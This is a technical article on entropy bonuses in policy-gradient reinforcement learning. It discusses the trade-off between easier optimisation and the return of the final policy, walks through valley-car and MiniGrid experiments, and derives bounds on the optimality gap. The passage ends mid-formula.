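# Entropy bonuses in policy-gradient reinforcement learning: easier optimisation against the return of the final policy

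## Policy gradients and entropy bonuses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One family of methods, policy-gradient algorithms, uses numerical parameters to determine how the agent chooses actions. These algorithms change the parameters in small steps, each in a direction estimated from sampled experience to raise the total reward.

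In practice, many of these algorithms add a bonus to the task reward for randomness, either in the actions the agent chooses or in the spread of situations it visits. Entropy is the usual measure of randomness, hence the name "entropy bonus". The bonus often makes learning easier, but it also changes the objective, so the behaviour that scores best with the bonus may earn less task reward than the agent could have earned.

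### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition rule p(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The agent receives a bounded reward r(s, a) after each action. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a history of states, actions and rewards.

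A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "return" for the discounted sum along a single history. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, give the name to the expectation of that sum, which is the quantity that matters for comparing policies:

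J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

J(π) can also be written in terms of the state-visitation distribution d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081, and the weights over all steps sum to one. J(π) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward over states drawn from d and actions drawn from π. A policy therefore affects its return through both the actions it takes in each state and the states it reaches, and there is an entropy bonus for each.

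### Gradient ascent from sampled histories

π_θ denotes a policy with parameters θ. When the set of actions is finite, a softmax usually turns scores, one per action, into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The scores are either the parameters themselves or the outputs of a neural network. A tabular policy has a separate score for every state and action and can represent any action distribution to arbitrary precision. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the network commonly outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. Gradient ascent repeats the update θ ← θ + η∇J(π_θ), where η is the step size.

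The agent seldom knows the transition rule, so it cannot compute this gradient exactly. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it from histories that the current policy generates:

∇J(π_θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) · Rₜ ],

where Rₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onward. The factor ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and Rₜ scales the step by how well things went afterwards. Most modern versions subtract a baseline from Rₜ, typically an estimate V(sₜ) of the expected return from that state. The subtraction leaves the average unchanged and cuts the noise. Methods of this kind go by the name actor–critic, the policy being the actor and the value estimate the critic.

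The weakness of policy-gradient methods is that the policy being trained also generates the data. Once it puts nearly all its probability on one action, the histories contain almost nothing about the others. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016) write in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards* that plain maximisation of expected reward is prone to getting stuck in a local optimum. Bolland and colleagues describe the main theoretical condition for convergence as a policy that stays sufficiently random during learning. Neither softmax nor Gaussian policies guarantee this by themselves.

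### Entropy and the two bonuses

The entropy of a probability distribution p over finitely many outcomes is H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x), where an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. With four actions, the entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39 if each has probability 0.25, about 0.94 if one has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and about 0.17 if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. If one action is certain, the entropy is zero. The maximum entropy for a set A of actions is log |A|. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this maximum to bound the harm that an action-entropy bonus can do.

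For continuous actions, entropy is an integral that can be negative, in which case the entropy bonus acts as a penalty. For example, a uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, while a uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.5 has entropy log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

An algorithm with bonuses maximises a learning objective L in place of J:

L(θ) = J(π_θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ Jᵢ(π_θ).

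Each Jᵢ is the expected discounted sum of one intrinsic reward, meaning a reward that the algorithm supplies and the task does not. Each λᵢ ≥ 0 is a weight. For action entropy the literature often calls the weight a temperature and writes τ or α. Some intrinsic rewards pay for surprise, such as the error of a model that predicts the next state. The entropy bonuses pay for doing, or being, what the current policy makes unlikely:

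- for actions, −log π_θ(a|s);
- for states, −log d(φ(s)), where φ(s) is a feature of the state and d(φ(s)) is the discounted share of time spent at that value of the feature.

The feature may be the whole state or only the part where variety seems useful, such as a vehicle's position without its speed. The action bonus in state s, averaged over the policy's actions, is the entropy of π_θ(·|s), and the state bonus, averaged over the states the policy visits, is the entropy of the distribution of features.

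The weight matters only relative to the scale of the task reward. With four equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, the discounted action bonus totals about 139, so a weight of 0.01 contributes 1.39 to L. That is negligible when task returns are in the hundreds and dominant when they are below one. Multiplying every task reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the weight by ten.

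A policy that picks uniformly among the actions in every state maximises action entropy, but it may visit little of its environment. For example, if reaching a distant room takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start, a uniform policy succeeds on about one attempt in a thousand. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, make the general point that a bonus for action entropy alone ignores the policy's influence on which states it visits.

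State entropy alone is highest for a policy whose visits spread as evenly over the features as the transitions allow. Such a policy does not necessarily learn about the environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a three-state problem in which one opening action would reveal an unknown fact about the transitions. Every policy that maximises state-visitation entropy in this problem instead goes to a random, uninformative state and stays there. This is possible because the visitation distribution d averages over runs. If half the runs stay in one state and half in another, the average is even although no single run visited both.

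### Bonuses that move with the policy

Engineers have long added hand-written shaping rewards to guide learning. In a corridor task with the goal at the right-hand end, Bolland and colleagues try one that subtracts 1 for every step left and nothing for a step right. This penalty is a fixed function of the state and action, whereas both entropy bonuses depend on the policy's own probabilities. An action with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.69. After training has raised its probability to 0.9, the same action in the same state gets 0.11, and an alternative with probability 0.1 gets 2.30. The reward function therefore changes with every update, always in favour of whatever has become rare. Potential-based hand-written bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the plain entropy bonuses lack this guarantee.

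The dependence on θ also complicates the gradient. Differentiating Jᵢ gives one term for the policy's effect on which actions and states occur, and another for its effect on the bonus itself. Implementations usually drop the second term. For the exact bonuses above, this term averages to zero, so dropping it introduces no bias, although Bolland and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as biased. The average of ∇ log π_θ(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the gradient of the sum of all the action probabilities, and that sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. The same argument applies to d. The serious difficulty with the state bonus is that the algorithm has to estimate d from samples, which takes extra computation, and errors in that estimate do bias the gradient.

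The action bonus is closely related to a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. When the reference is uniform, the penalty equals log |A| minus the entropy, so for a fixed number of steps it ranks policies exactly as the entropy bonus does.

### Where the bonuses came from

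Williams and Peng (1991) introduced action entropy to policy-gradient learning in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They used variants of REINFORCE to search for the optima of several deterministic test functions. These problems had no states: the learner proposed a point, received its value and proposed another. The variant that also maximised entropy did especially well on the more hierarchically organised functions. The term "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" and the extension to long sequences of decisions came later.

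State entropy as an objective is more recent. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could usefully learn in an environment with no reward signal. They proposed that one natural answer is a policy whose discounted state distribution is as uniform as possible. Because their problem had no J, state entropy could not conflict with it until later work added state entropy to a task reward.

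### Entropy in the update or in the reward

Under the single name of entropy regularisation, published algorithms do two different things with action entropy. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the actor–critic algorithm A3C, whose policy update follows

∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)(Rₜ − V(sₜ)) + β∇H(π_θ(·|sₜ)),

with β as the weight. They found that the entropy term discouraged early convergence to poor deterministic policies. The term acts only on the state at hand, since Rₜ and V count task rewards alone. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for continuous control that *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes, also puts entropy into the reward that the critic learns to predict. The critic then estimates a soft value, which includes the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later.

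A small example shows the difference between using entropy only in the update and adding it to the reward. An agent chooses between two doors. Behind the left door, a single available action ends the episode with reward 1. Behind the right door are four actions, each of which ends the episode with reward 0.9. Let λ = 0.1 and ignore discounting. The policy with the highest return always goes left. With entropy only in the update, the agent balances the doors' values, 1 and 0.9, against the entropy of its choice between them. It ends up choosing each door with probability proportional to exp(value/λ), so it goes right 27% of the time. With entropy in the reward, the choice among four actions adds 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14 to the right door's value. This raises its soft value to 1.04, and the agent goes right 60% of the time. Its expected task reward drops from 0.97 to 0.94.

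Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the update-only version "naive" and the version with entropy in the reward "proper", because only the proper version follows the gradient of an entropy-augmented return. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, use the more neutral terms "entropy cost" in policy improvement and "entropy reward" in policy evaluation. The objective L above puts entropy in the reward. The two versions coincide when an episode is a single decision, as in the experiments of Williams and Peng, but in longer problems a theorem about the maximiser of L does not necessarily apply to A3C, which uses the update-only version.

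The theoretically proper version has no clear practical advantage over the naive one, which includes entropy only in the update. Schulman and colleagues compared the two on Atari games with an entropy weight of 0.01, 320 million frames of training and three random seeds. The proper version did as well or possibly better, even though the settings were tuned for the naive version. In a much larger comparison on continuous control, Yu and colleagues found that soft actor-critic tended to perform comparably or better with entropy only in the update. The Atari comparison had too few runs to be strong evidence against this.

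### The question the bonuses raise

Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and such a policy has zero action entropy. A positive weight on action entropy therefore pulls the learner away from at least one of the policies it is meant to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a large weight favours highly random behaviour, while a small one brings the objective close to ordinary reward maximisation. At zero weight, L equals J. But a weight near zero does little about the local optima and premature convergence that led people to add the bonus.

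Maximising L yields a policy with high J if the maximiser of L has near-optimal return and gradient ascent can find it. Bolland and colleagues formalise the first condition as coherence and the second as pseudoconcavity.

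## Two requirements on the learning objective and why they conflict

Let θ* be parameters that maximise the return J(π_θ), and θ† parameters that maximise the learning objective L(θ). Bolland and colleagues call L ε-coherent if

J(π_θ*) − J(π_θ†) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the optimality gap, so an objective with a gap of 3 is 3-coherent and 5-coherent but not 2-coherent. Both terms are task returns, so the gap does not include the bonus, however much it adds to L. The gap also compares only policies that θ can describe. If all of these are poor, an objective can have a gap of zero and still lead to a poor policy.

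The second property is that L is pseudoconcave, meaning that its gradient ∇L(θ) is zero at its global maximum θ† and nowhere else. This excludes lower local maxima, saddle points and plateaus. A pseudoconcave function does not have to be concave. For example, the bell curve exp(−x²) curves upwards in its tails, but its gradient is zero only at its peak, so following the gradient uphill leads to the peak from either side.

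### From one maximum to a near-optimal policy

With exact gradients, the two properties almost guarantee a near-optimal policy. Suppose the gradient of L changes by at most M times the change in the parameters, and the step size η is at most 1/M. Each update then raises L by at least (η/2)‖∇L(θ)‖². Since L cannot exceed its maximum, these increases have a finite sum, so the gradient must shrink towards zero. If the parameters also stay within a bounded region, they converge to θ†, because pseudoconcavity ensures that the gradient is zero only there. Coherence then ensures that the return of this policy is within ε of the best.

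The bounded-region condition matters for softmax policies. A softmax gives an action probability one only in the limit of infinite scores, so when the best policy is deterministic, J has no maximiser at any finite θ. The best θ is also never unique for a tabular softmax policy, because adding the same constant to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes tabular softmax policies, for which theorists have proved the most.

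Bolland and colleagues say in a footnote that they simplified it. Most convergence proofs rely on a weaker property, invexity, which means that every stationary point is a global optimum. Gradient dominance, a stronger property, also limits how far L can be below its maximum when the gradient is small, and so gives a rate of convergence. In the same footnote, they set aside the further assumptions that noisy gradient estimates require. They treat the noise separately, with two criteria on the gradient estimates.

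### The conflict in principle

Ideally, a bonus would remove every local optimum without changing the best policy. To show that no method can guarantee this for all tasks, Bolland and colleagues use a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. As Bolland and colleagues word it, L is coherent with ε = 0 in every Markov decision process with given states, actions and discount factor only if L equals J for all θ, and the bonuses are then potential-based. A potential-based bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of the state. In the discounted sum over a whole history, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. L and J therefore differ by at most a constant and have the same local optima.

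If a designer chooses a bonus that guarantees a gap of zero on every task, the learning objective keeps every local optimum of J. To reshape the objective, the designer has to tailor the bonus to the particular task or accept a positive ε.

The 1999 theorem does not cover the entropy bonuses, because they are not fixed functions of states and actions. The example of the two doors showed that the action bonus can change the best policy, and the state bonus can too. Suppose an agent's first action leads permanently to one of two states, with rewards of 1 and 0 per step. With a state bonus of weight λ, the policy that maximises L picks the worse state with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). This probability is 12% at λ = 0.5 and 0.005% at λ = 0.1, and it is above zero for every positive λ.

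The two arguments rule out a gap of exactly zero on all tasks, but they do not show that the conflict is severe, because a bonus could still have a gap too small to matter. The requirements do not conflict on a task where J is already pseudoconcave. A bonus can also fail both requirements, by moving the best policy and leaving a local optimum in place.

The return of the policy that maximises L never rises as the weight grows. Suppose policy A maximises L at a small weight and policy B at a larger one. B must collect at least as much bonus as A, because otherwise A would still have the higher L at the larger weight. At the small weight, A has at least as high an L as B with no more bonus, so its return must be at least as high. Hence a larger weight never improves coherence. There is no such rule for pseudoconcavity, because a larger weight makes L resemble the bonus more closely, which helps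 only if the bonus has no local optima of its own.

### A car between two valley floors

Bolland and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2024, without the theorem. They presented the trade-off as something they had observed in one small problem, which they chose so that the whole objective could be plotted on a contour map.

A car moves along a valley with two floors separated by a peak. It starts at rest on the higher floor, at x = −3, and the lower floor is at x = 3. The reward at each step is the depth of the valley at the car's position, so the best plan is to cross the peak and stay on the lower floor. The controller draws its force from a Gaussian with mean K(x − 3) and a spread set by σ, and K and σ are its only parameters. A negative K pushes the car towards x = 3, harder the further away it is, and a positive K pushes it away.

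The doctoral thesis *Reimagining Exploration* (Bolland, 2025) gives the remaining details. The simulator clips the force to between −10 and 10 and the position to between −4 and 5. It advances in steps of 0.1 time units, adds a little noise of its own to the force, and stops after 100 steps. The discount factor is 0.99.

The return has two maxima in this two-parameter space, a global one of 71.8 and a local one of 62.2. This is probably because a car that stays put collects the reward of the valley's upper floor throughout, while a push too weak to clear the peak lifts the car to where the reward is lower. Gradient ascent on the return alone can therefore end at either maximum, depending on where it starts.

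Bolland and colleagues then mapped L with each entropy bonus at three weights. For the state bonus, they used the car's position as the feature and ignored its speed. The table gives the task return, excluding any bonus, of the policies at the maxima of L.

| Bonus | Weight | Return at the global maximum of L | Return at the local maximum of L | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 0 |
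| State | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 0.0 |
| State | 0.1 | 71.7 | none | 0.1 |
| State | 1 | 68.6 | none | 3.2 |
| Action | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 0.4 |
| Action | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 | 2.7 |
| Action | 0.5 | 64.1 | none | 7.7 |

With the state bonus at weight 0.1, L has a single maximum and the best policy's return falls by only 0.1. With the action bonus, L has a single maximum at only one of the weights tried, 0.5, where the return falls by 7.7 to 64.1. That is barely above the local maximum of 62.2 that the bonus was supposed to help the learner avoid. At weight 0.1, the action bonus lowers the return by 2.7 and still leaves the local maximum in place.

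Whether a bonus improves the average result depends on how often the learner would get stuck at the worse maximum without it. If plain gradient ascent finds the better maximum with probability p, its average result is 62.2 + 9.6p. The action bonus at 0.5 gives 64.1, so it improves the average only if p is below about 0.2. The state bonus at 0.1 improves it unless p is about 0.99 or higher.

The three weights are far apart, so 7.7 may overstate the loss of return needed to remove the local maximum with the action bonus. That maximum disappears at some weight between 0.1 and 0.5. The loss cannot shrink as the weight grows, so at that weight it is between 2.7 and 7.7. By the same reasoning, the loss for the state bonus is between 0 and 0.1. Testing more closely spaced weights could narrow the difference between the bonuses but not reverse it.

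### Why noise is the expensive remedy here

The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its spread and not on its mean, so the action bonus in this problem depends only on σ. At any fixed σ, the bonus adds the same amount to L for every K, which leaves the shape of the objective along the K axis unchanged. It can therefore remove the poor maximum only by raising σ until the return no longer has a second peak in K.

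Bolland, Louppe and Ernst (2023), who introduced the valley problem in *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation*, plotted the return against the controller's gain for several fixed variances and found a single extremum once the variance was large enough. But the action bonus also raises σ at the good maximum, so the learned controller keeps shaking the car after it reaches the lower floor, and each excursion up the slope reduces the reward.

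The state bonus rewards visiting a spread of positions, and a car passes through many positions when it crosses the valley, so the bonus and the task favour the same behaviour up to a point. This probably explains why the final policy's return is only slightly lower at weight 0.1. The result depends heavily on the problem. If the best policy were to stay at the starting point, the bonus would work against the task.

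### The missing limit on σ

Gaussian entropy has no upper limit, since each doubling of the standard deviation σ adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the entropy at every step. The return is bounded because the position is bounded. For any positive weight on action entropy, L therefore grows without bound as σ increases. It has no global maximum over positive σ, so θ† does not exist and neither criterion applies.

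Bolland and colleagues draw their maps for σ from 0 to about 4 and specify no upper limit, so their figures for the action bonus are best read as describing the maxima within that window. At a weight of 0.01 this limitation hardly matters, because doubling the noise adds only about 0.44 to L over 100 discounted steps, and it takes more than twenty doublings to make up for a loss of 10 in return. At 0.5, one doubling adds about 22, more than twice the difference between the two original maxima. At any positive weight, the global maximum moves to the noisiest edge of the window if the window is wide enough, and at 0.5 it need not be very wide.

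Much of the extra entropy would have no effect on the car. Once the noise is large compared with the clipping limits, nearly every draw becomes a full push to the left or right, and widening the Gaussian further increases the bonus but changes almost nothing else. If the policy itself produced only actions between −10 and 10, its entropy could be at most log 20 ≈ 3.0. The state bonus already has such a limit, because positions lie in an interval of length 9 and their entropy is therefore at most log 9 ≈ 2.2.

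### What the criteria leave out

Coherence and pseudoconcavity are sufficient conditions, but gradient ascent often succeeds without them. The state bonus at 0.05 leaves two maxima, but a learner that starts in the right region still reaches 71.8. The definitions don't cover how large that region is or whether a typical starting point lies inside it. An objective with a hundred local maxima is not pseudoconcave, but this does no harm if all of them are nearly optimal.

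Checking the criteria is also harder than using a bonus. Bolland and colleagues drew the maps by estimating the state-visitation distribution from samples, separately for every pair (K, σ), which they note would not scale to complex problems. They report the returns to one decimal place without error bars, so sampling error could account for some of the difference between 71.8 and 71.7, but the contrast with 64.1 is too large for sampling error to matter.

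A hand-written bonus does nearly as well in the valley. In the 2024 version, Bolland and colleagues added a fixed function of position to the reward, chosen to make the total reward concave. L then has a single maximum with a return of 71.1, a gap of 0.7, which is slightly worse than the state bonus at 0.1. The hand-written bonus needs no estimate of where the policy goes, but the designer must already know the shape of the valley and the position of the target. The result suggests that the state bonus helps because of how it reshapes this particular reward, not because of anything specific to entropy. Bolland and colleagues call entropy bonuses "only heuristic strategies" and suggest changing the weights during training where the two criteria conflict.

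### Neural-network policies in mazes

For larger problems, Bolland and colleagues trained neural networks on seven mazes from MiniGrid, a standard collection of small grid worlds. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay idle. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1000, and in the version that tests the two criteria, every action except idling gives a reward of −1. An agent that has not yet found the target can get stuck, because it can improve its return by learning to stay idle. The discount factor was 0.98, and the weights were 0.5 for the action bonus and 0.25 for the state bonus. They approximated the true state-visitation distribution with a mixture of ten Gaussians and ran each combination five times.

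In two of the mazes, an empty 8-by-8 room and a layout of four rooms, training on the return alone worked well, and both bonuses led to lower returns. Bolland and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimality gap, assuming that each run found the global maximum of its own objective. In the other five mazes, training on the return alone often left the agent idle. Both bonuses prevented this. Agents trained with the state bonus reached the target, while those trained with the action bonus tended to choose actions uniformly at random and did not reach it.

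The failed runs with the action bonus must have stopped somewhere other than the global maximum of L. Bolland's thesis describes the failure as coherence with a large ε, but the definition of L does not support this. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.98, the action bonus at weight 0.5 can add at most 0.5 × log 4 × 50 ≈ 35 to L. An agent that takes as many as 80 steps to reach the target still has a return of about 160 after the penalties for its moves. A policy that never reaches the target therefore cannot be the global maximum of L, and the true gap in these mazes is at most 35.

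Bolland also offers a better explanation. He suggests that the random policy only looks like a local optimum of L in the sampled data, because the agent almost never comes across the target. In that case the failure lies in the gradient estimates, which neither coherence nor pseudoconcavity describes.

The maze results support the valley finding that a bonus can remove a trap but can also lower the return where there is no trap. They are weaker evidence for ranking the two bonuses, because each was tested at only one weight.

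An experiment that appears only in the 2024 version had a different result. Bolland and colleagues used a set of rooms in which the agent had to reach switches to open the passageways, again with a penalty of 1 for every move. When trained on the return alone, the agent ended up idling in four of five runs. Both the action bonus and the state bonus led to optimal policies, with a gap close to zero.

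For the idling runs, they also took five gradient steps on L from each set of parameters the learner had passed through. From parameters reached in the first several hundred updates, these steps raised L and lowered the return, even where the return had already stopped improving. L therefore did not share the return's trap. From later parameters the steps no longer raised L, which Bolland and colleagues attributed to the optimisation algorithm.

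## How far the best policy moves as the weight grows

Bolland and colleagues measured the optimality gap in the valley problem at three weights for each bonus. When a problem has finitely many states and actions, simple arguments bound the gap in advance from the weight, the discount factor and the number of actions or states. Sharper arguments show how fast the gap shrinks as the weight falls. All these results concern the exact global maximiser of L, which an algorithm may not reach.

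### The trade between return and bonus

The previous section argued in words that a larger weight never raises the return of the policy that maximises L. A short proof also shows how much return the extra bonus costs. Let B(π) be the expected discounted sum of the bonus, so that L = J + λB. Let π₁ maximise L at weight λ₁, and let π₂ maximise it at a larger weight λ₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

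J(π₁) + λ₁B(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) + λ₁B(π₂)

J(π₂) + λ₂B(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) + λ₂B(π₁)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(B(π₂) − B(π₁)) ≥ 0. The bonus total therefore cannot fall as the weight grows. Rearranging each inequality separately gives

λ₁(B(π₂) − B(π₁)) ≤ J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ λ₂(B(π₂) − B(π₁)).

The left-hand side is at least zero, so the return cannot rise. Over a small increase in λ, the return falls by about λ for every unit the bonus total rises. In the valley, the return fell by 5.0 as the action weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, so the bonus total must have risen by between 10 and 50.

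The proof requires only that both maximisers come from the same set of policies, so it covers state entropy as well as action entropy, and neural networks as well as tabular policies. With two bonuses, if the designer raises one weight and holds the other fixed, J plus the other weighted bonus cannot rise. J alone may still rise if the other bonus falls. If the designer multiplies both weights by the same factor, the original result holds.

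As in the valley, training with a larger weight can still give a better policy if the larger weight removes a local maximum where gradient ascent would have stopped.

### A bound proportional to the weight

Let π* be the policy with the highest return and π† the policy that maximises L. For action entropy, three lines bound the gap between them:

J(π*) + λB(π*) ≤ J(π†) + λB(π†)

J(π*) − J(π†) ≤ λ(B(π†) − B(π*))

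J(π*) − J(π†) ≤ λ log|A| / (1 − γ)

The first line holds because π† maximises L, and the second rearranges it. The third holds because entropy over a finite set of actions is between zero and log|A| at each step, so B(π*) is at least zero and B(π†) is at most log|A|/(1 − γ). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives the bound in this form.

For state entropy, the total discounted bonus is the entropy of the state-visitation distribution divided by 1 − γ. That entropy lies between zero and log|S|, where |S| is the number of states, so the same three-line argument bounds the gap by λ log|S|/(1 − γ). If the bonus depends on a feature of the state, the number of feature values replaces |S|. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A state made up of 100 on–off variables has about 10³⁰ possible values, but log|S| is only 69, which is 50 times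 the logarithm for four actions.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is large when the discount factor is near one, but returns grow by the same factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), and the action bonus reduces the return by at most a fraction λ log|A| of that maximum. This bound guarantees a loss of no more than 1% of the maximum if the weight is at most 0.0072 with four actions, or 0.0014 with a thousand.

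Replacing B(π*) with zero discards information. If several policies share the highest return, the second line holds for each of them, and the most random one gives the tightest bound. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give this tighter version in terms of the KL divergence from a reference policy. With a uniform reference and half of the actions optimal in every state, log|A| in the bound becomes log 2, however many actions there are. Similarly, a state bonus lowers the return only slightly if the best policy already visits states almost evenly.

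### The exact solution for a single decision

When the problem has one state and the agent makes one decision, the maximiser of L has a simple formula. Define

q(a) = exp(r(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σₐ exp(r(a)/λ).

This is the softmax of r/λ. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = λ log q(a) + λ log Z. Substituting this into L(π) = Σₐ π(a)(r(a) − λ log π(a)) gives

L(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖q).

Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the unique maximiser is π = q. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this solution is biased at every fixed positive weight, and that the bias disappears as the weight goes to zero.

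The ratio of the probabilities of actions a and b is exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ), so it depends only on the difference in their rewards, measured in units of λ. In problems with many steps, the maximiser has the same form in each state, with the soft value of each action in place of its reward. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) derives analogous formulas for penalties based on other divergences, in which another function replaces the exponential.

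With two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, the loss of return equals the probability of the bad action, 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). This is the same expression as the earlier one for a state bonus and two permanent states. With 1,000 actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0, the loss is 999/(999 + e^(1/λ)). The table compares these losses with the linear bound λ log|A|, taking γ = 0 because there is only one decision.

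| Actions | Weight λ | Probability of the good action | Loss of return | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.999998 | 0.000002 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.38 |

With two actions, the loss in return grows gradually with the weight, and the good action stays more likely than the bad one at every weight. With 1,000 actions, the policy nearly always picks the good action at a weight of 0.1 but usually picks a bad one at 0.2.

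This happens because the bad actions together can contribute as much to L as the good action. Always choosing the good action contributes 1. Choosing evenly among the 999 bad actions gives no reward but adds a bonus of λ log 999, or about 6.9λ. The two contributions are equal at λ = 1/log 999 ≈ 0.145, where the best policy chooses the good action with probability one half. With n actions, the threshold is 1/log(n − 1), or about 1/log n for large n. It falls slowly as n grows, to about 0.072 for a million actions. If the good action's reward is x instead of 1, the threshold is x times as large.

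A weight that works well with a handful of actions can therefore fail with a thousand, even if the rewards are on the same scale. The example is deliberately extreme, because all 999 alternatives are worthless. If many of them were nearly as good as the best action, the policy would still spread its probability widely but would lose little return.

### Continuous actions

The linear bound requires entropy to lie between zero and log|A|, and continuous actions can break both limits. If actions are unbounded, L may have no maximum, as happened in the valley. Restricting actions to an interval bounds entropy from above but not from below, because entropy goes to minus infinity as a distribution narrows to a single action. The best policy for the task usually picks a single action in each state, which makes B(π*) minus infinity and the right-hand side of the second line infinite.

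Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, encounter the same obstacle in continuous-time control. The optimal policy is typically a point mass, and its KL divergence from the available reference policies is infinite. An error bound that contains this divergence is also infinite, however small the factor multiplying it.

An infinite bound does not mean an infinite loss. One way round the problem is to compare π† with a slightly blurred version of the best policy. For a single decision, suppose that actions lie in an interval of length ℓ and that the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance. A uniform distribution over an interval of width λ that contains the best action loses at most Kλ in return and has entropy log λ. Using it in place of π* in the derivation bounds the gap by

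Kλ + λ log(ℓ/λ),

provided that λ is no larger than ℓ. This still goes to zero with the weight, though slightly more slowly than λ itself. For their class of control problems, Sethi and colleagues prove that the bias vanishes as the weight goes to zero if the reference distribution explores sufficiently.

If the reward has a smooth peak, such as r(a) = −a², the policy that maximises L has a density proportional to exp(−a²/λ), which is a Gaussian with variance λ/2. Its expected loss is also λ/2, or 0.005 at a weight of 0.01. For a vector of m actions with the same quadratic penalty on each, the loss is mλ/2. The loss is proportional to λ because there are always actions slightly worse than the best one, and the policy spreads over them.

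Without some smoothness, the gap need not shrink as the weight goes to zero. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) give an artificial example with one state and actions between 0 and 1, where only the action ½ earns a reward. A policy with a probability density has zero probability of choosing exactly ½, so its return is zero. The uniform distribution maximises L at every positive weight, and the gap stays at 1 however small the weight becomes. Jhaveri and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the optimal values vary continuously with the action.

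### The exponential rate in finite problems

In the two-action example, the loss at a weight of 0.1 is about 1,500 times smaller than the linear bound. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss in every finite discounted problem eventually shrinks in this way. Their exponent depends on how much return a single mistake loses. Let V*(s) be the best achievable return from state s, and Q*(s, a) the return from taking action a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. The action's shortfall is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), and Δ is the smallest nonzero shortfall over all states and actions.

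The theorem uses a normalised return R = (1 − γ)J, which keeps returns on the scale of a single reward. Müller and Cayci multiply the entropy penalty by the same factor, so λ has its usual meaning, and they divide the factor out of Δ. Δ is therefore measured in the ordinary units of J. If π† maximises L and λ is at most 1, then

R(π*) − R(π†) ≤ (2r_max / (1 − γ)) · e^Δ · λ^(−c) · e^(−Δ/λ),

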